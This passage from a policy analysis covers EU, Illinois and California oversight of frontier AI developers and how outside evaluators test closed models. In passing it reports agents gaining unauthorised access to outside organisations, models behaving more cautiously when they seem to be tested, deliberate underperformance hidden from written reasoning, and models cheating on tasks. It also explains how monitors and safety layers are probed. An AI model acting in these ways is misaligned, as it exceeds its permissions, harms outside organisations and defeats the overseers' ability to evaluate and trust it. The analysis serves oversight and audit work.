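Signatories must also have qualified outsiders evaluate the model. The Code makes an exception if the new model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if the company searches early and cannot find a qualified evaluator. Article 55 of the Act requires evaluation but doesn't say who must do it, so a company that has not signed the Code could try to persuade the AI Office that its internal tests are good enough. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, has nonetheless described outside testing of very capable models as an obligation under the Act.

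The deadline for a first incident report depends on what happened. It runs from the day the company learns that its model was involved:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights;
- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

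The cybersecurity category covers a gap in California's law, under which a company need not report stolen weights until someone is hurt.

The public gets much less information. Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only if necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can remove sensitive commercial information. Companies that also operate in California have to publish their frameworks anyway.

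OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral were on the Commission's first list of signatories in August 2025. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. DeepSeek and Alibaba were not on the list. The Commission later wrote, in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, that most of the relevant providers had signed. The companies that refused have the same duties under Article 55 as those that signed, but the AI Office has to assess their compliance case by case.

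### The Commission's powers

For the first year, the AI Office could only talk to companies about their compliance. It still prefers to start with such talks, but since 2 August 2026 it has had stronger powers if they fail:

1. It can request documents and other information under Article 91.
2. It can evaluate a model under Article 92.
3. It can require a provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, under Article 93.
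4. It can fine a provider under Article 101.

*Article 92* of the EU's AI Act allows the AI Office to evaluate a model if a company's answers are not enough to judge its compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk. The office can use its own staff or appoint independent experts. The Commission can demand access through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". It must state the legal basis and reasons for the demand, the deadline, and the fines for refusing.

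Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), officials evaluating a model may ask for its weights, the machines that run it, and the ability to inspect and change its internal state while they use it. They may also ask for every level of access that the company's employees have, and the company may not impose limits that would seriously hamper the evaluation.

The Commission can also make the company switch off any logging of what the evaluators do. Without this power, a company could learn which questions officials asked and train the next version to answer them well. An evaluator with these powers could learn everything that published weights would reveal and also examine the system that customers use.

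The regulation also requires the Commission to consider whether an outside expert has had a contract with any provider during at least the previous 12 months. The company can object if it thinks the expert fails to meet the legal criteria. Experts must keep what they see secret and have adequate security, because a copy of the weights would be as valuable to a thief as the original.

If there is an urgent risk of serious damage, the Commission can order temporary measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It needs only initial evidence that the company broke the Act. Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act gives officials a comparable power.

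The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* lists the grounds for a fine, which include refusing access to a model, giving officials incomplete or misleading information, and breaking the Act's other rules. The Commission must show that the company acted intentionally or negligently, and must let it respond to the preliminary findings. The company can challenge a fine in the EU's Court of Justice.

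### Requests for information since August 2026

The AI Office used its new powers within a month. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. In one, the office asked makers of advanced models about security, independent evaluations and how they monitor models after release. It sent the other, which included questions about copyright compliance, to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed training summaries and had not taken part in informal talks.

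Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August and calls them legally binding. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, dates the first ones to 24 August and reports that they were titled "Simple request for information" (Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Ignoring a request would be risky whatever its title, because Article 101 specifically allows fines for model providers that fail to comply with a request under Article 91. The title suggests that companies could ignore the requests, which Mondaq explains is true of simple requests about AI systems, the products built on models.

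By then the AI Office had more urgent questions to ask about the summer's incidents. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic had disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. In September a Commission spokesperson said it was high time for providers to get their most advanced models under control, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

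In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating both companies. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), the companies had first handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests.

Virkkunen told Portuguese journalists on 9 November that all the companies had answered the August requests and that the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions three days earlier. DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* reports that the Commission asked how many incidents had happened, which took place in Europe, which models caused them, and what the companies had changed since.

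Virkkunen confirmed that the companies had reported incidents to the AI Office, as the Act requires. This is a better result than California got under SB 53. But she admitted that the Commission did not have complete information and had learned of some cases from the press. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she thought companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. A duty to report cannot solve that problem, because a company can report only what it has noticed. The AI Office would have to examine how companies monitor their models, one of the subjects it asked about in August.

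By early December the requests had not led to a formal case. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The Commission had not announced any fine or compulsory evaluation of a model.

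### Does the Act cover a model still under test?

OpenAI and Anthropic may have a good legal defence. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 51*, excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Constantin reports that lawyers think this exempts the tests from the Act. If they are right, the EU's law has much the same weakness as California's, and a company could have no duty to report an attack by a model it had not yet released.

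The Commission can answer that Article 55 makes providers assess risks from a model's development as well as its release and use. Providers must also notify the Commission as soon as they know that a model will meet the systemic-risk condition, which can happen long before the model goes on sale. These duties would make little sense if the Act did not apply to a model until its release. Similarly, Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could show a failure to assess risks during internal research.

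The Commission has the better argument for a model that a company is preparing to sell, and its argument is stronger still if the model was already on the market when the company tested it. Its case is much weaker for a model built only for a company's own staff. Such a model may never be "placed on the market", yet it could be the company's most capable. A court may have to decide what the exemption covers, unless legislators clarify it first.

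### Trusting the AI Office

Under this system, the public must trust officials whose work it mostly cannot see. The public cannot read the unredacted model reports, the incident reports or the companies' answers, and the Commission has not named the companies that received the August security questions. If the AI Office accepted a poor answer because its staff did not understand the technology, outsiders would probably never find out. Critics doubt that the office has enough technical staff to match companies that employ many of the world's best AI researchers.

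Some evidence supports this doubt. Etailment reported in September that the Commission was still building its own secure environments for testing advanced models, more than a month after it gained the power to demand access to those models. Until the environments are ready, the AI Office will depend more heavily on the companies' own accounts or on outside experts.

The Commission has help from a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser, the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate, according to its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The AI Office has also set up a confidential channel for whistleblowers to report what a company left out. A small staff can do a lot if it can bring in specialists and give them an employee's level of access. But the panel first met only shortly before enforcement began, so it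 has little record to judge.

Companies may also use confidentiality to slow officials down. The University of Oxford Faculty of Law (2025) warned that trade-secret claims would make enforcement harder. Once the Commission opens formal proceedings, the implementing regulation, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, lets it require a company to justify each claim and supply a version of the document without the secrets. If the company does not, the Commission may assume that the document contains no secrets. It can also disclose information when there is an overriding interest in doing so, after giving the company a chance to object.

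Publishing the weights would let outsiders check some of the AI Office's technical conclusions, but it would not show them whether officials had asked the right questions or followed up on the answers. The Commission could show this without revealing trade secrets by publishing how many incident reports it receives, how many models it evaluates and why it closes a case.

The Commission's reasons for its decisions will be especially important in the cases of OpenAI and Anthropic. Donald Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and Bloomberg reports that formal proceedings could increase tensions with the United States. If the Commission drops the cases without explanation, the public will be unable to tell whether the evidence was weak or the Commission wanted to avoid a trade dispute.

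## Illinois's compulsory audits and California's register of auditors

The EU's AI Office uses its own staff and experts it appoints to check frontier developers. In 2026 Illinois and California turned instead to private auditors, similar to the accounting firms that check a company's books for investors. From 2028 Illinois will require the largest developers to hire an independent auditor every year. California has written rules for AI auditors but doesn't require any developer to hire one.

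### What Illinois requires

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), Illinois was the third state, after California and New York, to regulate large AI developers with a law of this kind, and the first to require a yearly independent audit. Most of the law closely follows California's SB 53. It applies to the same companies, requires a framework covering the same ten subjects and uses the same narrow definition of a critical safety incident.

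The main addition in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* is the audit. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with section 10, which repeats SB 53's rules on frameworks, model reports, internal-use summaries and misleading statements. The audit therefore covers compliance with both the statute and the developer's own framework.

The duty to report incidents is in section 15, so on a literal reading the auditor can ignore it. But section 17 allows a company to comply by following an equivalent federal rule only if that rule includes audits of incident reporting "substantially equivalent" to those in the Illinois act. The legislators apparently thought the act's own audits covered incident reporting.

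An auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or contracting with experts on frontier model safety, and must follow generally accepted auditing standards, but it does not need a licence. It can see all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of whatever the company has published. The company may make the auditor read them on company premises and restrict note-taking and copying. The act does not mention letting the auditor test the model.

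The lead auditor signs a report that covers:

- whether the company has substantially complied;
- any material deviations, the reasons for them, and recommendations for better compliance;
- the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority;
- who carried out the audit, what they examined, and how they handled conflicts of interest.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency agency and the Attorney General. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the act lets the company redact that copy too. An auditor may therefore see far more than the officials who decide whether to fine the company, although the Attorney General could presumably obtain more through a lawsuit.

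A company that skips the audit or doesn't follow its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for later violations. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. The act gives private citizens no new right to sue, but it doesn't change their rights under other laws.

The act gives no reason for starting audits only in 2028. Capitol News Illinois reports that legislators moved the date back from 2027. They also clarified auditors' qualifications, the contents of the audit and the protection of company secrets, after concerns from Senate Republicans, Anthropic, the state's emergency agency and the organisation Secure AI. The delay gives auditors time to prepare, and audits will begin on the same day as the Illinois duty to have a framework, 1 January 2028. But California has required the largest developers to publish frameworks since January 2026, so auditors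 could have started earlier on those.

A company that grows into the "large" category after that date has 90 days before the duty applies. The act sets no deadline for finishing the first audit, so the public may not see a report until late 2028 or 2029.

Some other duties start sooner. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* gives 1 January 2027 as the date the law takes effect. From then, large developers must register with the emergency agency and share the cost of running the system, so Illinois will know which companies must be audited.

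### California's register and its verifiers

Newsom signed two laws on auditors on 9 September 2026. AB 1405 regulates anyone who carries out a *covered AI audit*, an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. The law would probably not cover a laboratory that only measures how well a model can hack. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered audit without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency.

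Registration is easy. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an auditor supplies its contact details, any qualifications it holds, the California laws under which it works, a description of up to 500 words and its standard operating procedure. It need not pass an examination, and the state must publish a notice that registration is not an endorsement.

The rules on conduct are stricter:

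- The auditor may not have an interest or relationship likely to impair its independence. A reasonable fee does not count as one.
- It may not audit its own work, such as a safety process it designed for the company.
- Nobody working on the audit may seek or accept a job with the company while it is under way.
- The auditor may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the company with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.

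The audit report must give the evidence for its results, suggest a remedy for each deficiency where appropriate, and describe whether the company followed its internal safety standards. It must also list the limits of the audit, including important gaps in the auditor's access. That list is especially useful with a closed model, because readers can learn what the company did not let the auditor see. However, AB 1405 only requires the auditor to give the report to the company, and neither the auditor nor the company has to publish it or send it to the state.

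If the agency finds that an auditor has broken the rules, it can remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's standards for independence and reporting instead, and California's accountancy board investigates complaints against them.

The second law, SB 813, creates a higher, voluntary status for auditors. The Government Operations Agency can designate an auditor as an *independent verification organization* if it has shown expertise in assessing the risks of AI and choosing methods to measure them. Under the law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency must consider applicants' technical staff, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies they assess. It must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation. Designated organizations must report every year on their methods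 and any relevant changes in their funding, but the law does not require them to disclose their findings about each company.

An earlier version of SB 813 was much more ambitious. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, it would have set up a state commission to write minimum standards for complying with the law and advanced standards for recognising systems that went substantially further. Legislators removed the commission and the standards on 24 August, about two weeks before Newsom signed the bill. BSA, a trade association for software companies, welcomed the change in a letter but still called the framework for verifiers premature.

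Newsom soon decided that the timetable was too slow. His *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), issued on 18 September, moved the deadline for SB 813's application requirements and criteria from 1 January 2028 to 1 May 2027. He also told the agency to have the register of auditors running by 1 December 2027, 13 months before AB 1405 required it. The order did not change the start date of the ban on unregistered audits, so registration will be voluntary for the first 13 months.

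### What an audited company gains in court

Illinois gives an audited company no legal protection if someone sues it for harm. California gives a little, through one clause in SB 813. If someone claims that an AI system caused harm, an audit under a standard identified through SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A court can consider the audit and still hold the company liable. The clause does not create immunity, limit damages or require the court to presume that the company took reasonable care.

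The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) describes the bill's first version, which would have given companies far more by granting them civil immunity for harms caused by a model if a private body designated by the Attorney General had certified it. People injured by a certified model could have lost their claims because a private certifier had made a mistake. Companies would also have had a strong reason to seek the most lenient certifier.

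Lawyers writing for Mondaq think courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor under the final clause, but they say the clause's exact meaning is unclear. It does not specify which side an audit helps. Suppose an auditor warns a company that its misuse filter is faulty, the company does nothing, and a criminal then uses the model to attack a hospital. The hospital's lawyers could use the report as proof that the company knew about the fault. A cautious company might therefore prefer not to commission a voluntary audit, especially if it expects the auditor to find faults.

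It is also unclear which audits qualify. With the commission gone, the state no longer has to write its own standards. It only has to identify and consider existing ones when it writes its criteria for verifiers, and those criteria were not due until May 2027. The clause was therefore of no practical use to OpenAI when California's Attorney General sued the company in November 2026 over cyberattacks by its agents.

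### Three questions an audit can answer

People often talk about an audit as though it shows that a model is safe. An auditor might be answering any of three questions:

1. Did the company follow its plan?
2. Is the plan adequate?
3. Is the model safe?

A hypothetical company's framework includes a test of 200 questions about growing and altering viruses, and requires stronger safeguards if a model answers more than 160 correctly. A new model gets 148. The company records every answer, a senior committee reviews the score as the framework requires, and the company publishes the result on the day of release. An auditor re-marks a sample of the answers, reads the committee's minutes and finds that the company followed its framework.

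A virologist then examines the plan itself. Working virologists average 90 correct answers on the same test, so the model easily beat the experts without reaching the company's threshold. The company also tested the model without web search, although its customers have it. With web search, the model scores 172, above the threshold. The company passes on the first question but fails badly on the second.

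Neither result settles the third question. The model might be safe anyway, perhaps because the company blocks most virology requests even though its framework doesn't require this, or because written advice cannot get a novice through the laboratory work. A model can also be dangerous in a way the company didn't foresee, even if its plan was good.

Illinois's compulsory audit mainly answers the first question. Its auditor would have to report that the invented company had substantially complied, and the act would not require the auditor to comment on the threshold. California's covered audits have a similar focus, because they examine the controls a company needs to comply with the law, and SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. The designated verifiers under SB 813 are supposed to have the expertise for the second and third questions, but no company has to hire them.

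An answer to the first question would still be useful. When OpenAI and the Midas Project disagreed over whether OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex, no independent person had to take a position. An auditor in Illinois would have to state in writing whether the company had substantially complied and explain any material deviation. The auditor might accept the company's reading of an ambiguous rule, but investors and officials would at least have a signed opinion to question.

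Compliance audits give companies another reason to write vague frameworks. To prevent this, someone other than the companies would have to set minimum standards for the frameworks.

### Who pays the auditor

All three laws let the company choose and pay its auditor. The table sets out their safeguards.

| Safeguard | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 | California SB 813 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | Fee cannot depend on the result | Fee must be reasonable | Market rates; fee cannot depend on the result |
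| Staff who change sides | No specific rule | No job-seeking during the audit; 12-month gap for some former employees | Left to conflict-of-interest policies |
| Expertise | Experience of engaging frontier safety experts | Team needs suitable skills, but the state does not test them | State assesses applicants |
| Readers of the findings | Public and state, with redactions | Company | No publication rule |
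| Action against a bad auditor | No specific sanction | Removal from the register | Suspension or loss of designation |

The Illinois act bars a company from offering its auditor a bonus for a favourable report. But the company hires an auditor every year, so an auditor that writes a harsh report may lose the next contract. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies. His remark, reported in CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, is more persuasive because METR is one of the organisations under this pressure.

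Supporters of audits answer that an auditor's reputation is worth more than any one client. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* points to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the energy company Enron's books and collapsed as a result. But this example weakens their argument, because Andersen had one of the best reputations in the business and still approved the accounts. Enron paid it about $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for work other than the audit.

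The US Congress concluded that reputation was not enough and passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The Act created a public board to inspect the firms that audit listed companies, banned those firms from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and had independent directors choose the auditor instead of managers. The board's inspectors still judged that auditors had gathered too little evidence in more than 40% of the audits inspected in 2023, although the inspectors deliberately pick risky audits. AB 1405 partly copies the consulting ban by stopping auditors from reviewing their own work. None of the three state laws provides for regular inspections of auditors, and California's agency investigates only after a complaint.

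Sarbanes-Oxley also bars a company from using an auditor if one of the company's top financial officers worked on the audit in the previous year. Earlier versions of AB 1405 had a comparable rule that stopped auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it, but legislators cut this to the period of the audit itself. An auditor who hopes to work at a frontier laboratory can now write a lenient report and apply for a job there within days of finishing it.

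There is good evidence from another industry that the method of payment matters. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan describe their two-year experiment in Gujarat, India, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. The auditors tended to report levels just below the legal limit when the true levels were higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution.

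The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from the payment alone. A judgement about a safety framework is also far harder for a second team to repeat than a pollution reading. But that difficulty makes biased auditing of AI harder to catch, which strengthens the case for not letting the company choose its auditor.

### Too few auditors, and too close to the industry

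Compulsory audits need qualified auditors, and few people outside the developers can judge the safety of a frontier model. Illinois requires auditors to have experience with frontier safety experts, which excludes firms with no knowledge of the subject but also favours the few organisations that developers already use. California's exemption for accountants brings in a much larger profession with long experience of independence rules, though accounting firms would still have to hire people who understand AI.

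Auditors also lack agreed standards. At a hearing on AB 1405, a witness for the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill "premature" because nobody had objective standards for judging an auditor's quality. According to Citizen Portal, she warned that a register without such standards would create distrust. The Transparency Coalition's chief executive replied that businesses could not work without audited financial statements. But accountants check those statements against detailed accounting rules, whereas the Transparency Coalition itself acknowledges that the only generally recognised framework for managing AI risk is voluntary. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US federal agency, published that framework in 2023.

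The Chamber is right that standards are missing, but waiting for them is not obviously better. Auditors have little reason to develop methods until companies have to pay for audits. AB 1405 is a reasonable compromise because it requires auditors to use recognised standards where appropriate ones exist and to disclose what they could not assess.

Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) reports that a September 2026 paper Bogen co-wrote for the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights organisation, warned of two further dangers, capture and "regulatory moats". Capture means that a watchdog comes to serve the industry it watches. Regulatory moats are rules that protect established companies from new competitors.

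Industry capture could begin when the standards are written. SB 813 requires the agency to set up working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts. The state needs the engineers' knowledge, and rival companies have some reason to expose one another's bad practices, but they share an interest in tests that all of them can pass. The bill also requires a report to the legislature on the groups' findings, which gives outsiders some chance to notice if the industry has shaped the tests to suit itself.

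The risk that audit costs will protect large companies from smaller competitors is a lesser problem for now. A $5 million audit would take 1% of the revenue of a company with $500 million a year, but only 0.01% of the revenue of one with $50 billion. Illinois spares start-ups this cost by exempting companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and California requires no audit. The risk would grow if customers or courts began to treat a voluntary audit as the minimum a careful company should do.

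The CDT paper also notes that industry proposals mostly concern catastrophic risk and may miss harm to civil rights. This criticism applies to Illinois's audit, which covers a framework for catastrophic risks. California's laws are broader. For example, an auditor registered under AB 1405 could examine whether a hiring program complies with a state discrimination law.

Bogen is mainly concerned with what happens after an auditor finds a problem. She argues that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", and cites the limits of outside checks in finance and aviation. Illinois has one such tool, a penalty the Attorney General can seek if the audit reveals that a company broke a promise. But neither Illinois nor California lets an auditor delay a release or order a repair, and in California the company can keep a bad report to itself.

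### California's proposals of November 2026

Newsom's September order also asked for advice on stronger laws, including whether to place verifiers inside the largest developers and require them to check safety frameworks and risk assessments. The state's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, drew on four outside experts. Its proposals address several weaknesses in the existing laws.

Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the state would set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment. An auditor could then fail the invented company for setting an inadequate threshold, even if the company had followed its own plan perfectly. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* describes a scheme in which licensed verifiers would turn the standards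 into tests and give regulators their unredacted findings.

The report also suggests that California consider having officials assign auditors to companies, which is close to what the researchers did in Gujarat. This would weaken the commercial pressure that Saurous described. But it would not create more qualified auditors, and officials would need enough expertise to set good standards and recognise a poor audit. The proposals are not binding, and legislators could not introduce bills to adopt them until they returned to Sacramento on 7 December.

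## How outside evaluators examine a closed model

An auditor can read documents and question staff to check whether a developer followed its plan. Someone also has to test the model to learn whether it is safe, and the value of the tests depends on how much access the developer gives. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), evaluators usually give the model a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses.

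Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that rigorous audits require more than black-box access, which lets an evaluator see only a model's inputs and outputs. White-box access also lets the evaluator inspect the model's weights and internal activity, while "outside-the-box" access covers material such as training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results. Evaluators can also get intermediate access, such as a version of the model without its safeguards or permission to fine-tune it.

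### What each level of access can reveal

With black-box access, an evaluator uses the model much as a customer does. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls this the minimum for an informative audit, because it produces evidence about the system itself and not just the company's description of it. Black-box testing can show that a safeguard fails. If a tester gets the model to write working malware, that result outweighs any document about the quality of the filter.

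Showing that a safeguard works is much harder than showing that it fails. If a model fails on a proportion *p* of requests, the chance that an evaluator sees no failure in *n* random tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so an evaluator who runs 3,000 tests without a failure can be fairly confident only that the failure rate is below 0.1%. On a service that handles 100 million requests a day, that could still mean nearly 100,000 failures a day. The calculation also assumes that the test requests resemble real ones, but attackers search for unusual requests that get past the safeguard.

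The model may also behave differently during a test. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes an experiment in which Transluce, a non-profit AI laboratory, gave models the same tasks but varied who appeared to be asking. The differences were small on average, but the models tended to give more cautious answers to people who seemed to work for AI companies. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do, which makes the problem harder to detect.

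When a model with safeguards declines to plan a cyberattack, it might be unable to plan one, or it might be able to but trained to refuse. Evaluators can find out which if the developer switches off the outer filters and gives them a version that it has not trained to refuse.

Fine-tuning can uncover an ability that a model does not show even when nothing prevents it from doing so. OpenAI's experiment with GPT-6 Astra suggested that a model could do badly on purpose without revealing this in its written reasoning. An evaluator who suspects this can train the model on a few correct solutions and test it again. If its score rises by far more than those examples could have taught it, the model probably had the ability already. This would not prove that the model was hiding anything, because the training might only have taught it the right format for its answers.

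White-box access lets evaluators look for information that doesn't appear in the model's output. For example, they can record the model's internal activity while it handles obvious tests and ordinary requests, and look for a pattern that distinguishes the two. If the pattern found in the obvious tests also appears during a safety test, the model may have detected that it was being tested. It may instead be responding to something else the tests have in common, such as their formal wording, so evaluators have to check further. White-box access also makes attacks more efficient, because a computer can calculate which small changes to a request would most increase the chance of a harmful answer, while a black-box tester has to find them by trial and error.

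Evaluators can learn from documents and staff how a model came to behave as it did. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* says that METR, a non-profit evaluator, proposes to investigate incidents by reading transcripts, interviewing employees and studying the training conditions that might have encouraged the behaviour. If a model cheated on a task, this evidence could show that training had repeatedly rewarded it for cheating. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who told Krywko that he had audited about 30 AI companies, thinks people are more useful than files, because an auditor with a million documents can do nothing without someone to explain them.

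This last kind of access does not automatically include the others. A company could let an evaluator interview anyone and still withhold the weights. The evaluator would then know a lot about the company's decisions but have to trust the company's own measurements of the model.

### Inspecting a secret model without copying it

Developers object that deep access could leak their most valuable property. Toby Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022) offered a way to reduce this risk. Under structured access, the developer keeps the model and lets others use it through an arrangement that limits what they can do and prevents them from copying or altering it. An ordinary API is a simple example.

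Shevlane wrote mainly about releasing models safely. Benjamin Bucknall and Robert Trager applied structured access to outside research in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (2023). They reviewed the kinds of access used in published safety studies and interviewed researchers about what they needed. They found that too little access often held research back, but that how much researchers needed varied greatly by subject. They recommended research APIs, which could let an approved researcher fine-tune a model or read some of its internal activity while the weights stayed on the developer's machines.

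Kembery and Reed want companies to decide such permissions in advance. A company would test how each kind of access changes what a model can do, assess each group of users, and publish the conditions for granting or revoking access.

Developers already protect their secrets by supplying special versions of a model through an API, making evaluators sign confidentiality agreements, and giving them company computers to use in company offices. These measures cannot stop evaluators from remembering what they saw, so companies also worry about where evaluators work next. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, the companies and evaluators have discussed having employees watch embedded teams at work and barring an evaluator at one company from working at another at the same time. Watching the teams would protect secrets but could discourage staff from speaking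 frankly.

Running the test in a protected computing environment would require less trust between the developer and the evaluator. Some chips can keep data encrypted so that even the machine's owner cannot read it, and can produce a signed record of which program they are running. The developer would load its weights, the evaluator would load the test questions, and the chip would release only the score, so neither side would see the other's material.

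Chip makers sell the hardware, but using it to audit frontier models is still mostly a proposal. The method suits a fixed test better than an investigation in which evaluators base each new question on the last answer. Someone would also have to confirm that the developer had loaded the same model it gives to customers.

*Frontier AI Auditing* suggests another new method, in which an AI system reads material too sensitive to share and gives the auditor a summary or analysis. The auditor would have to trust that system, and if the developer supplied it, the developer would in effect be describing its own files. The paper also suggests showing the most sensitive material to only a few members of the audit team, on the developer's premises. Developers could do this immediately.

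### Four levels of assurance

Readers of an audit need to know how much the auditor took on trust. The January 2026 paper therefore proposes four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs:

| Level | What it involves | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A time-limited audit, mainly of particular systems, which relies heavily on what the company provides | The peak of current practice |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a broader look at the whole organisation | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
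| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions and a fuller examination of systems, procedures and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Continuous checking that can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The move from AAL-1 to AAL-2 matters because a test of one model can miss dangers elsewhere in the company. A model that passes every test may still be easy to steal, or its developer may be using a more dangerous one internally. The paper proposes that auditors examine computing hardware and management as well as the models.

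It also proposes that auditors list the conditions under which each conclusion holds, and that a conclusion lapse automatically when one of them changes. For example, a finding that a model refuses dangerous requests would lapse if the company retrained the model. Auditors could periodically review slow-changing subjects such as management, while software would monitor the model's public service continuously.

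Some of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could gain work if companies adopted the scheme, so its case for more auditing deserves careful examination. But the admission that nobody can yet do an audit at the two highest levels is more credible because it comes from people who would like to sell such audits. Given this limit, even a good audit in 2026 could not rule out that a determined company had deceived the auditor.

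### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body within the British government, has technical experts but no legal power to demand a model. It can still learn a lot about closed models by agreement with their developers. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's arrangement with AISI as voluntary, like its separate one with the US government.

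In 2025 AISI tested whether people could get help with biological weapons from ChatGPT Agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer, or from the then-unreleased GPT-5. According to TMCnet's *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with US CAISI and UK AISI*, OpenAI gave AISI unreleased prototypes, internal policy documents and versions of the models with some protections removed. AISI could also read the chain of thought of the models that monitored requests for signs of misuse.

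This access allowed AISI to test the layers of protection separately. A dangerous request might fail because the main model refuses it or because a monitor blocks the answer. If the main model always refuses first, a tester never learns whether the monitor works. Once the developer removes the refusals, the tester can see which dangerous answers the monitor misses. The monitor's reasoning can show why it missed them, so the developer can fix the general fault instead of blocking a single phrase.

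AISI and OpenAI met weekly, and AISI sent more than a dozen reports of vulnerabilities. OpenAI responded by making engineering changes, adjusting how it enforced its policies, and training its models further. A single test just before release would probably have been less useful, because AISI could not have checked the fixes and tried again.

This account comes from OpenAI, which had reason to present the work as a success. Still, the reports and repairs are good evidence that outsiders found faults the company had missed, even though the model's weights were not public.

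AISI's lack of legal powers limits what it can achieve with its findings. OpenAI chose which versions to provide, and AISI could not have forced it to hand over a different model, share its internal logs, make an employee answer questions or delay a launch. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, can demand access and fine a company that refuses. AISI has so far depended on companies wanting its help, and they are more likely to want it when they expect AISI to find faults they can fix than when it might find a reason not to release the model.

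### The promises of September 2026

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies should slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up. As a first step, he proposed embedded evaluators, outsiders who would work inside a company with nearly the same access as an employee. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, they would check whether the company followed its safety practices, report incidents, and assess the training process as well as finished models.

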